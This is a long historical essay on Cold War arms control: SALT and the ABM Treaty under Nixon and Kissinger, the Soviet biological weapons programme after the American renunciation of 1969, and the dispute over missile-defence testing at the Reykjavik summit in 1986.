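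The best chance for a ban on MIRVs probably came before Nixon took office. Garthoff believed that Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, were prepared to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABMs in the autumn of 1968, when American MIRV testing had barely begun. The Soviet Union had agreed that summer to discuss strategic arms, but the talks did not take place after it invaded Czechoslovakia. By April 1970 Nixon, whose consent was needed, preferred having MIRVs to any ban, so there was no zone of agreement on MIRVs, whatever Moscow wanted.

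Nixon and Kissinger did misjudge the technology, or at least how soon their rival would have it. In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year agreement on offensive missiles, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. Nine months later he told an American negotiator that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would be "an unbelievable strategic problem". The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974. Kissinger had been warned. In 1969 Smith's agency had calculated that 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each would give the Soviet Union 3,200 accurate warheads to aim at American silos. It expected this by 1978, which may have seemed far enough away to be worth the risk.

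### Two channels, two positions

While Smith's delegation negotiated in Helsinki and Vienna, Kissinger was secretly meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They had set up this back channel in February 1969. At the first meeting, Nixon told Dobrynin that progress on arms depended on progress elsewhere, by which he largely meant Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. Moscow had only limited influence over North Vietnam's negotiators, so it could hardly supply this help. The demand also gave Soviet leaders the impression that the United States was not really interested in disarmament.

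In June 1970 Dobrynin used the channel to suggest a separate agreement on ABMs. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger answered on July 9 that the United States would not limit ABMs without limiting offensive missiles too, because Soviet missiles might otherwise be able to destroy the American ones in a first strike. Dobrynin said Kissinger knew that the Soviet Union did not intend a first strike. Kissinger replied that he "knew no such thing", and that in any case what mattered was what reasonable people could infer from the weapons.

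The Americans also got different impressions from two Soviet representatives. At a concert in Vienna, the head of the Soviet delegation, Vladimir Semenov, handed Smith a note that seemed to suggest joint action against countries that provoked a nuclear crisis. Kissinger thought it came close to proposing an alliance. Dobrynin told him that the delegation had drafted the wording, that he himself had had doubts about it, and that Moscow would drop it if it got in the way. An American who knew only of Semenov's note would have overestimated how much the proposal mattered to Moscow.

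Smith often knew only that much. When Kissinger prepared a private message to him in July 1970, an aide remarked that the draft gave Smith "very few details", according to notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. Even Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who handled Soviet affairs on Kissinger's staff, had threatened to resign that April because Kissinger would not tell him his views on SALT.

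The two American positions were furthest apart in January 1971. Smith wanted to explore a complete ban on ABMs and wrote to Nixon about it. Two days later, Kissinger offered Dobrynin a deal in which the Soviet Union would keep its defence of Moscow and the United States would have three sites protecting missiles. On May 20 Nixon announced an understanding, negotiated in the back channel, to work on ABM limits together with some limits on offensive weapons. In July Semenov asked Smith about banning ABMs altogether, but Nixon would not let Smith pursue the idea, on the grounds that it would endanger the understanding.

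Soviet officials could therefore hear one American preference in Vienna and another in Washington. If they believed the White House, they were right about what the president would accept. Smith was in a worse position because he could not know whether a Soviet statement was a response to him or to Kissinger.

### The offer that Moscow accepted

Nixon had wanted 12 Safeguard sites, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first two, and the vice president had to break the tie. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, explains that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce far better defences than the Soviet Union could build. The vote convinced them that Congress would not pay for the full system, so they came to support a strict limit that would stop the Soviet Union from building a full system either. Smith and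 the Secretary of State, William Rogers, had already wanted a strict limit because they thought ABMs would undermine deterrence. Maurer describes the two camps' compromise as partly a "creative misunderstanding", but they had been arguing for months, and he does not show that either was mistaken about what the other wanted.

In April 1970, alongside the MIRV proposal, the United States offered to limit ABMs to defending each country's capital. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, but Soviet leaders had already decided that an ABM race was not in their interest, and the offer let them keep the system around Moscow. They immediately accepted the offer in principle.

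Kissinger's misreading of a Soviet preference probably helped. He might not have made the offer if he had known that Moscow would accept it, since he and Nixon tried to get out of it over the next year. The Pentagon had also begun to regret the offer. In the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they protected missiles in the Midwest, so Laird and Packard called for four American sites to one Soviet site. The delegations argued over unequal numbers for most of a year. The Pentagon then wanted thousands of small interceptors beside American silos, with the Soviet Union still confined to Moscow, but Nixon and Kissinger thought that Moscow would accept only equality. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites, one for its capital and one for a missile field, and the two governments later reduced this to one each.

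The Soviet Union fairly consistently wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences and to keep its system around Moscow. The University of Virginia Press's *Nixon and Arms Control* adds that an agreement on ABMs alone, which Moscow formally proposed in December 1970, would have let it continue modernising its offensive missiles. Kissinger saw this too, and held back the ABM agreement to get limits on those missiles. In 1972, Nixon was still linking the two. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*, he told the delegation to make clear that his final decision on ABMs would depend heavily on the offensive agreement.

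Both governments therefore preferred low ABM levels to a race, and they signed a treaty that set them. They may have missed a chance at a complete ban, mainly because of timing. In August 1970 the United States offered a choice between no ABMs and defences for the two capitals, and the Soviet Union stayed with defending the capitals. By the time Semenov asked about a ban in July 1971, Nixon no longer wanted to discuss one. Nobody knows how serious Semenov's enquiry was. But Nixon's refusal was deliberate, so if the two sides did miss an opportunity, it was more because American preferences changed than because of a misunderstanding.

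### Can a misunderstanding help?

In *Constructive Illusions*, Grynaviski (2014) argues that governments may cooperate more easily when they wrongly believe they understand each other, whereas most researchers assume that actual understanding makes cooperation easier. In a summary for a books blog, The Page 99 Test's *Eric Grynaviski's Constructive Illusions* (2014), he borrows the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's phrase "a superb agreement based on complete misunderstanding". He argues that real understanding can end cooperation by exposing conflicts of interest, identity or ideology that nobody can resolve.

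An assurance game shows how this could happen. In the earlier version where facing an armed rival alone was worth −5, Norland would hold back only if it was at least seven-eighths sure that Estmark would too. Suppose Norland is 90 per cent sure, because it thinks Estmark shares its belief that the weapon makes everyone less safe. Norland therefore holds back. Estmark does too, but because it cannot afford the weapon this decade. If Norland learned the real reason, it might wonder whether next year's budget would change Estmark's choice. Its confidence could fall to 80 per cent, and then it would arm.

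Norland was wrong about Estmark's reasons but right about what Estmark would do, and the argument depends on both. If Estmark had been secretly arming, the same illusion would have been a disaster. The illusion also has to last, which requires an agreement vague enough, or circumstances quiet enough, that neither side has to act on its own interpretation in front of the other. Each side must also be confident that it understands the other, because a government that knows it is guessing will ask questions.

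Grynaviski's *Constructive Illusions* (2014) draws its evidence from American and Soviet cooperation between 1972 and 1979, including the ABM Treaty. Some of the American documents fit his argument well. Spiers wrote in 1970 that agreement might be possible if the Soviet Union's basic aim was deterrence, as its delegates had said in Helsinki. After the Moscow summit of May 1972, Kissinger told senators that the danger of mutual destruction had produced a "commonality of outlook". But the known Soviet reasons for limiting ABMs had more to do with cost, Moscow's existing defences and freedom to improve offensive missiles. Americans who took the treaty as proof that both governments held the same theory of deterrence were probably wrong, and may have supported the treaty more warmly because of that mistake.

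It is harder to show that the treaty depended on this mistake. The Soviet Union accepted low ABM levels as soon as the United States offered them, and American officials wanted a limit because Congress would not pay for a large system. Neither side's position depended on believing that the other thought the same way.

### Two sides looking for an advantage

Maurer offers a different explanation of how governments with conflicting aims can sign the same treaty. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control. Some people want to reduce weapons and the influence of those who make them. Others want to stabilise deterrence by limiting the weapons that reward a first strike. Others want to gain an advantage over a dangerous rival by using an agreement to slow it down or move the competition to a field where their own country is stronger. An agreement can serve all three groups, especially if they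 are thinking about different periods. Smith got strict limits in 1972. Laird's side expected to work on better defences until Congress was ready to buy them, and made sure the treaty allowed research and gave each country a right to withdraw.

In Fearon's example of two sides dividing $100, overconfidence prevents a deal because each side holds out for a larger share. But overconfidence can help two governments agree to an arms treaty that leaves some of the competition open, because each may expect to win that part. The agreement on offensive missiles signed with the ABM Treaty allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. Kissinger was content with these limits because, as he told senators, the agreement "confined the competition" to technology, where he thought the United States was ahead. In a June 1972 letter, the administration counted about 5,900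 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union had the larger missiles, which would matter more once it had MIRVs to put on them.

There is good evidence that American leaders knew they were seeking an advantage. In May 1969 Dobrynin asked an American diplomat whether the United States insisted on superiority or would accept parity. That month, Kissinger advised Nixon to aim for an agreement that preserved equality "at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The historian James Cameron has argued that Nixon hid his real views on nuclear weapons because he could not reconcile them with those of Congress and the public. Soviet negotiators were hardly deceived, since they had sat through months of American demands for extra ABM sites. Their beliefs about American motives are less certain, because the available record is mostly American. Maurer notes that the evidence on Soviet motives is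 limited and mixed, though he sees some reason to think Soviet leaders also wanted a margin of superiority.

The arguments over MIRVs after 1972 help test the two explanations. At the Moscow summit Nixon and Brezhnev had signed a statement of principles that rejected attempts to gain unilateral advantage. A 1973 draft of principles for the next treaty, published by the State Department, again referred to "equal security and inadmissibility of unilateral advantage". Such vague wording could have let each side imagine that the other agreed with it, but Kissinger understood what Brezhnev wanted and hoped to get something else. He told Nixon that to Brezhnev equal security meant exactly the same treatment for both sides' MIRVs. The *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, from April 1973, included an option that would have left the Soviet Union with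 no MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Brezhnev flatly rejected this in May. In August Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

Grynaviski's explanation fits the next agreement better. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 launchers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. They had not settled whether the Soviet Backfire bomber counted as a strategic weapon, or how to count American cruise missiles. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier to agree on the numbers, and the talks stalled when the two sides tried to answer them in 1975 and 1976. Grynaviski could say that clarity had exposed a real conflict. A critic could reply that the conflict already existed and the vague agreement had only postponed it. The timing is consistent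 with both explanations. It is also consistent with Ford being reluctant to sign anything because he faced strong critics of détente in an election year.

The ABM Treaty outlasted détente, although from 1985 the two governments disagreed over what it allowed. It also outlasted any illusions they had about each other in 1972, which suggests that it depended more on their separate interests than on those illusions. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, under a clause that the Pentagon and Kissinger's staff had insisted on and the Soviet delegates had considered unnecessary.

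## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the Soviet response, 1969–1992

On November 25, 1969, about a week after the SALT talks opened in Helsinki, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Over the next three years the American government destroyed its stocks and began converting its laboratories to other work. In the same period the Soviet government secretly enlarged its own programme, which it then ran for nearly two decades in breach of a treaty it had helped to write. Officers told the programme's scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons, and some of the scientists probably believed it.

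### The renunciation and the treaty

When Nixon ended the American programme, it had finally succeeded after 25 years of effort, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The official explanation was that biological weapons were unpredictable. American officials also thought the weapons "lacked military usefulness", a phrase quoted in Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, had argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from developing a cheap alternative that others could copy. The first announcement left open what would happen to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon gave those up in February 1970, and Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson with persuading him.

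Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, separate from the talks on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that it then negotiated the final text with the United States, and that the two governments removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

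SALT could do without inspectors because satellites could count missile silos, but satellites couldn't show whether a laboratory was working on a vaccine or a weapon. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it sacrificed little by signing the Convention, but it had to trust the Soviet Union to give up its own. When the Soviet government ratified the Convention in February 1975, it claimed to have no biological weapons.

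### Who wanted the Soviet programme

According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved the expansion at the end of 1971. Historians know about the approval mainly from scientists in the programme's civilian branch, who had no access to decisions at that level. The Soviet papers from the time are still secret.

Those scientists mostly credited Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist in his thirties who advised the Politburo. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum on the need to apply the new biology to weapons. Several former colleagues thought he had little interest in weapons himself. In one possibly apocryphal story, he said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs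 but that offering one weapon would get "full support."

General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the military programme since the 1950s, also needed a new argument for it. According to Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists, the programme was producing so little by the late 1960s that the high command considered closing it. Some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Nixon's officials had reached a similar conclusion about their own programme, so Smirnov's opponents could have cited the American decision. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered that Nixon had lied and moved the work to universities and private companies. This is an inference from Smirnov's interests and from what Soviet officials said later, since no record of the discussion is public.

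Brezhnev took little interest in military detail and usually left such decisions to the Defence Ministry. If Smirnov did make this argument, he therefore had to convince fellow officers, who depended on military intelligence for their view of the United States.

### Did Soviet officials believe Nixon?

Zilinskas, and Leitenberg in his University of Maryland (2013) slides on the history they wrote together, describe several signs that Soviet officials did not.

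| When | What happened | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| August 1972 | The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories and complained of the visit's "superficiality" | The conversion to cancer research had barely begun, so there was little to see |
| After 1972 | The KGB told scientists in the programme that the Americans were doing the same work | The scientists say it never showed them any evidence |
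| 1977 | Two retired Soviet generals wrote in an American journal that the United States had long been studying "genetic weapons" | The American budget documents they cited dated from 1963 and 1970 |
| May 1990 | Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, told Gorbachev in a memorandum that the United States had a programme too | The same memorandum contained other disinformation |

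An accusation isn't good evidence that the accuser believes it. Since 1949, Soviet propagandists had accused the United States of using biological weapons, and in Central Committee papers from 1953, Soviet officials explained that the Korean War charges were fraudulent. The claim that the Americans had secretly continued their program was also convenient to tell scientists who had doubts about breaking a treaty.

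Some Soviet officials could still have sincerely believed that the American programme continued in secret. In 1970 an American army journal published a doctor's speculations about a future biological weapon. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers may have taken the article for American policy. The Soviet government also ran much of its own new programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, so some of its officials may have found it easy to believe the story that the Americans had hidden their work in civilian institutions.

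### The American deception

From about 1965, the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet weapons scientists. After the renunciation in November 1969, they added the claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former SALT negotiator Garthoff (2000) described how the operation used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, along with other sources. He asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

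Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" and says other government agencies did not know about it. The slides suggest that the CIA and the National Security Council learned of it in 1971, after the FBI briefed a group of State Department officials and one of them passed on the information. The operation stopped in the middle of that year. Nobody has established whether the agents sent a correction. Telling Moscow that the reports were false might have exposed the people who had delivered them.

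The false reports therefore reached Moscow while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case, and stopped a few months before the Central Committee's decision. The timing is consistent with the deception having influenced the decision, but Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded that it did not. None of the former officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of the deception, and it does not appear in the Central Committee papers he obtained or in any account of the 1971 memorandum. He also thinks Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where such work could have been going on.

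This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive. The Central Committee papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the decision, and whoever wrote them had no particular reason to mention an old intelligence report. Most of the scientists he interviewed would not have seen such a report. The book he wrote with Zilinskas is less definite. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it calls the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

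Zilinskas has also argued that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth because they could read the raw reports. But those reports included false ones planted as part of the deception, so the people with the best access may have been the most exposed to it.

### Fear, advantage or funding

A Soviet leader who expected to gain an advantage over the United States had to believe that Nixon had told the truth, or at least that the American effort was now small, whereas one who feared a secret American programme had to believe the opposite. The slides favour the explanation that Soviet leaders sought an advantage, and cite Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, for the view that the Soviet signature was pure cynicism. Zilinskas quotes a remark attributed to Brezhnev in 1971, that the Soviet Union would go along with the West for a while to get its credit and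 technology but would continue its "massive military programs". Neither Shevchenko's view nor this remark shows what Brezhnev thought about American biological weapons.

Either belief about the Americans would have served Ovchinnikov's and Smirnov's interests. Ovchinnikov could have told one general that the Americans were ahead and another that they had stopped competing. Different members of the leadership may well have approved the same programme for contradictory reasons, and Zilinskas's list of motives includes both answering American efforts and surprising the Americans with something they couldn't defend against.

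The desire for funding and influence is the best supported of these motives, because it explains who proposed the expansion and why they did so then. Fear of the Americans may have mattered mainly as an argument for winning over sceptical officers. If the deception had any effect, it was probably on these officers, though no document shows this. An officer who thought the old programme was useless would have found it harder to object to the expansion if intelligence reports indicated that the Americans were starting a better programme.

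### Why closing the laboratories did not convince Moscow

Nixon gave up stocks, factories and laboratories that had taken 25 years to build. But this was a weak costly signal, because an American government that planned to continue in secret could also have burned its old stocks, closed its best-known laboratories and invited reporters to watch. It would have kept its scientists and their knowledge, and could have justified employing them by pointing to the defensive research that Nixon allowed to continue. It would have lost even less if it expected the new biology to produce better weapons. The official explanation that the old weapons weren't useful also made the sacrifice look smaller.

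The Americans could show Petrovsky a particular building, but no number of visits could prove that there was no secret laboratory elsewhere. The closure of a military site gave Soviet officials who suspected universities and drug companies no reason to change their minds, since they would expect the site to close if the work had moved.

In these conditions, Soviet belief in the American government's public message depended heavily on whether its other messages agreed with it, and they did not. A Soviet analyst would normally give more weight to a secret report from a trusted agent than to a president's speech, because governments choose what to say in public. The people running the deception were relying on this habit.

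### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals where the Defence Ministry had a biological institute. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American officials suspected an accident at the institute, which would have been strong evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the Convention. The United States protested six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and Soviet diplomats responded by accusing it of harming the Convention or destroying détente.

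The Soviet explanation was possible, because people do catch anthrax from infected meat. General Piotr Burgasov, a senior Soviet health official, defended it in Geneva and the United States between 1986 and 1988, and some American scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible. The Reagan administration had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for use in South-East Asia, but according to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet programme never produced any. People who doubted that charge had a reason to doubt the Sverdlovsk charge too, even though it was true.

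Soviet citizens eventually began to ask questions too. In August 1990, *Military Secret*, by the journalist Zenova (1990), called for an investigation. Meselson led a team of American and Russian scientists to the city in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. They traced the anthrax to the institute after finding that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military compound.

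### Inspection comes late

The Politburo began discussing the Soviet biological weapons programme in November 1986, because a planned treaty on chemical weapons was likely to bring foreign inspectors. It decided to destroy the stocks but keep the research. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. In May 1990 the United States and Britain protested privately and offered to settle the matter without publicity.

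When Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, brought a draft reply to the Foreign Ministry, the deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher, and said he had heard that the Americans had one. By July 1991, Western leaders and diplomats had raised the subject with him or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Leitenberg attributes Gorbachev's failure to act partly to his political weakness in those months, when the KGB and the military also controlled much of what he was told.

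British and American experts visited Soviet sites in 1991, and their hosts continued to lie to them about what they saw. In December a Soviet team, including Alibek, toured sites in the United States. Alibek later wrote that the tour convinced him the American programme really had ended. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and defected in 1992.

President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention by running an offensive programme, and in April he ordered an end to it. He promised to dismiss the officials responsible, who had advised him to continue the programme, but he kept them in their posts. In September 1992 Russia signed a trilateral statement with the United States and Britain, promising access to its Defence Ministry's biological sites. Visits between 1992 and 1994 confirmed what the Americans and British had believed about the old programme, but the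 ministry's own institutes stayed closed.

The obstacle was reciprocity, which Britain had opposed from the start. If Russia opened its sites, it could ask to see American and British ones. This was a fair request from a government that sincerely suspected a hidden Western programme, but it also helped officials who wanted to stop the visits. Russian negotiators demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas and wanted every definition and rule settled before anyone entered a Defence Ministry site. The ministry repeatedly reversed concessions Russian diplomats had made, which suggests that it was mainly trying to keep inspectors out. The talks were over by 1996. The Russian government under Vladimir Putin again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

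### Would it have mattered if Moscow had believed Nixon?

The United States wanted to get rid of its biological weapons and did so without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet officials who decided the matter wanted a modern programme and were willing to sign a treaty that nobody could enforce. Western governments did not know how large that programme was until the defections, because Soviet officials deliberately misrepresented it. Some Soviet officials wrongly believed that the American programme had survived. Habitual suspicion, colleagues who stood to gain from it and the FBI's double agents all encouraged this belief, but nobody can say how many people held it or whether Brezhnev did.

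Both governments signed the Convention, so they found terms they could accept on paper. It is less clear whether Soviet leaders would have preferred to keep to those terms if they had known that the Americans were doing so. They might have stopped their weapons program if fear was driving it, but if they hoped for an advantage, they would have had more reason to continue, since they could have been the only ones with the weapons.

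Later events suggest that the truth would have made little difference. Soviet intelligence found no American site in twenty years, yet the Soviet programme kept growing for much of that time. The Russian military was still protecting its institutes after Soviet experts had toured the American ones. But by then thousands of people depended on the programme for their jobs, so its survival in 1991 is only weak evidence of what the General Staff would have done in 1971.

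The strongest argument that an opportunity was missed is that the officers who wanted to close the old programme might have prevailed if Smirnov had been unable to claim that the Americans were continuing theirs. This argument depends on Domaradskij's recollection that closure was a real possibility, and on the unproven assumption that Smirnov made that claim. A treaty with inspectors might have exposed the cheating sooner, but there is no sign that the Soviet government would have signed one.

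## Missile defence at the Reykjavik summit, 1986

President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. They came close to agreeing to scrap their strategic nuclear weapons within ten years, but could not agree on whether the United States could test missile defences outside the laboratory. The Soviet papers that might show what Brezhnev believed about Nixon's renunciation are still secret, but both governments' notes from Reykjavik are public, along with much of what their advisers wrote before and after the meeting. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, found no direct contradictions between the American and Soviet records. However, the American record of the last session exists in two versions, the second of which is the State Department's *Cold War* (1986). Commenting on that version, editors at the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's online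 archive suggest that American officials may have been nervous about how people would later interpret the summit.

Each government arrived having misjudged the other. In January 1986 Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the year 2000. He believed that Washington had dismissed this as propaganda, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). Many American officials had, but Reagan had welcomed it. On October 4 Gorbachev told his staff to prepare proposals with "breakthrough potential" and repeated that his goal was total abolition. The same day, a member of Reagan's National Security Council staff who specialised in the Soviet Union predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy" and that Reagan would have to draw him out. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* recounts that Secretary of State George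 Shultz had just told Reagan that the Soviets were talking from "our script".

### A treaty with two readings

Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a partly space-based defence that would destroy missiles in flight, in March 1983. The 1972 ABM Treaty was an obstacle to the programme because Article V forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. An agreed statement attached to the treaty separately covered defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, and called for discussions on limiting them if anyone created them.

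Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty negotiations, told the Senate in 1972 that the treaty's ban on development began when work moved from the laboratory to field testing. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading, arguing that Article V covered only the kinds of interceptor and radar that existed in 1972, because a separate agreed statement covered newer technologies. Under this reading, the United States could develop and test a laser weapon in space but not deploy one. Several of the treaty's negotiators disagreed. After protests from Congress and American allies, the administration said it would keep the Strategic Defense Initiative within the narrower reading for the time being, but insisted that the broader one was legally correct.

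An American promise to do only what the treaty permitted had therefore become ambiguous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, the Americans argued at the summit that the treaty allowed development and testing as well as research. Reagan told Gorbachev that a liberal and a strict interpretation had existed from the beginning, but the liberal one had been American policy, even in principle, for only a year.

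### Two ideas of stability

The legal argument reflected a disagreement about whether defences made war less likely, which the historian James Cameron traces in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025). In 1961 the American theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had argued that arms control should leave each side able to survive an attack and retaliate, so that neither had a reason to strike first. On this view, even a weak missile defence is dangerous. Suppose Estmark has 1,000 warheads and Norland has a defence that can stop 100. The defence would be almost useless against all 1,000. But if Norland struck first and destroyed 900 of them on the ground, it could stop the remaining 100.

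Soviet officials had good reason to think this way. Most of their warheads were on land-based missiles in fixed silos, and by 1979 only about 300 of those missiles would have survived an American first strike. American analysts thought as many as 650 might survive, so they underestimated how exposed the Soviet Union was. The Reagan administration saw the danger in the large Soviet land-based missiles and described its own new submarines, bombers and defences as stabilising. Cameron argues that the administration used the language of stability to justify tilting the nuclear balance in America's favour.

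The proposals at Reykjavik give some support to this argument. Reagan wanted to abolish ballistic missiles, which by American estimates carried 95 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads in 1980 and 74 per cent of American ones. The United States would have kept about a quarter of its arsenal, mostly on bombers, and the Soviet Union about a twentieth. Reagan may never have thought of it like that. He said missiles were worse than bombers because they arrived in minutes and nobody could recall them.

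### Four sessions

On Saturday morning Gorbachev proposed that the two countries halve their strategic weapons and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe. They would also promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for at least ten years, and would confine work on space weapons to laboratories. He dropped an old demand to count British and French missiles. Reagan replied that SDI would make it possible to eliminate nuclear weapons, and proposed a new treaty to replace the ABM Treaty. According to the White House's notes, Gorbachev objected that "we want to preserve it, you want to destroy it".

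That afternoon Reagan read out a long prepared answer, mostly about ceilings and sublimits. Gorbachev handed him a sheet of data on both arsenals and suggested cutting every category in half. Reagan found this interesting, and they left it to their experts, who worked through the night. The American group, under Paul Nitze, argued mostly from proposals Washington had made in January. When they explained that the United States would go on developing SDI while both sides disarmed, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, answered that this required "an exceptional level of trust" and that his side could not accept it.

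On Sunday morning the leaders settled the terms for medium-range missiles. Neither side would have any in Europe, but the Soviet Union could keep 100 warheads in Asia and the United States could keep 100 on its own soil. They made no progress on the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev said his proposals had to be accepted or rejected together, and Reagan asked whether they were really going to leave with nothing. They decided to hold one more session that afternoon, which had not been scheduled. After an hour's break during that session, Reagan returned with a final text.

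| | Soviet text | Final American text |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty | None for ten years | None for ten years |
| Work on defences | No tests in space of space-based components; laboratory work allowed | Research, development and testing that the treaty permits |
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic weapons | Halve strategic weapons |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate the remaining strategic weapons | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
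| After that | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both | Either side may deploy defences unless they agree otherwise |

Gorbachev asked why the American text mentioned strategic weapons in one place and ballistic missiles in another. Reagan said he had received a message during the break that the Soviets cared mainly about ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said the Soviets meant bombers too, and Reagan called it a misunderstanding on the American side. The two leaders then quickly went further than either text. Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

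Within days the two governments described this exchange differently. In his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), Reagan said he had offered to eliminate ballistic missiles. An American spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Dispute Reagan's Iceland Position* (1986) said the two sides had discussed destroying all nuclear weapons but that the Americans had never formally proposed it. That may be correct, since Reagan had agreed to the idea aloud but never put it in writing.

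### What "laboratory" covered

Gorbachev asked whether the American text had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan said it had. They argued about it for the rest of the meeting.

Gorbachev took "laboratory" to cover mock-ups, prototypes and samples, as long as they stayed indoors, and he said that Reagan could truthfully tell Americans he had not given up SDI. He was less clear about what the word excluded. His written text banned only tests in space. The Soviet record, published in Moscow in 1993 and translated by an American government service as *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, shows him also refusing to let weapons out "in the atmosphere". Neither version dealt with a test range on the ground. In his last offer, he said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan banned tests in space. In the American notes he adds the laboratory clause again at that point,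 but the Soviet notes do not mention laboratories there.

Reagan objected to the word "laboratory" partly on practical grounds, because researchers eventually have to test their work outdoors. He was also concerned about how the word would be understood at home, where he had promised not to give up SDI and conservative critics were already attacking him. In the Soviet record he says that the word has "its own particular meaning and subtext" and that people would accuse him of capitulating. When he asked Gorbachev to suggest another word, he was treating the dispute as one about appearances that a substitute might resolve. But he also refused to keep tests out of space, and changing the word could not have resolved that disagreement.

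In the notes of the four sessions, neither leader asks which tests SDI would need before 1996, or when it would need them. The answer might have shown whether a ten-year restriction would seriously damage the programme or only embarrass Reagan.

The Soviets soon loosened their definition. On October 30 the Politburo discussed a position that would allow tests in the air and at sites on the ground, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. He had certainly moved, but Reagan had refused to give up tests in space. In November, when Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, raised new proposals on what the treaty allowed, Shultz refused to discuss them. His refusal suggests that the Americans cared about more than the wording, although by then Reagan was also losing authority because of the Iran-Contra scandal, in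 which his aides had secretly sold arms to Iran.

### The offer to share

On the first morning, Reagan responded to Soviet fears by offering to let Soviet representatives watch American tests and to accept an obligation to share any system that worked. He seems to have meant it. His main reason for wanting a defence was that a "madman" might build nuclear missiles after the great powers had destroyed theirs, and he compared it to the gas masks that people kept after governments outlawed poison gas. A defence against a third party would be no less useful if the Soviet Union had it too. He also argued from self-interest, saying that technology available to everyone would threaten nobody. According to the State Department's notes of the second session, he said he would abandon the project himself if he thought others would not receive the benefits.

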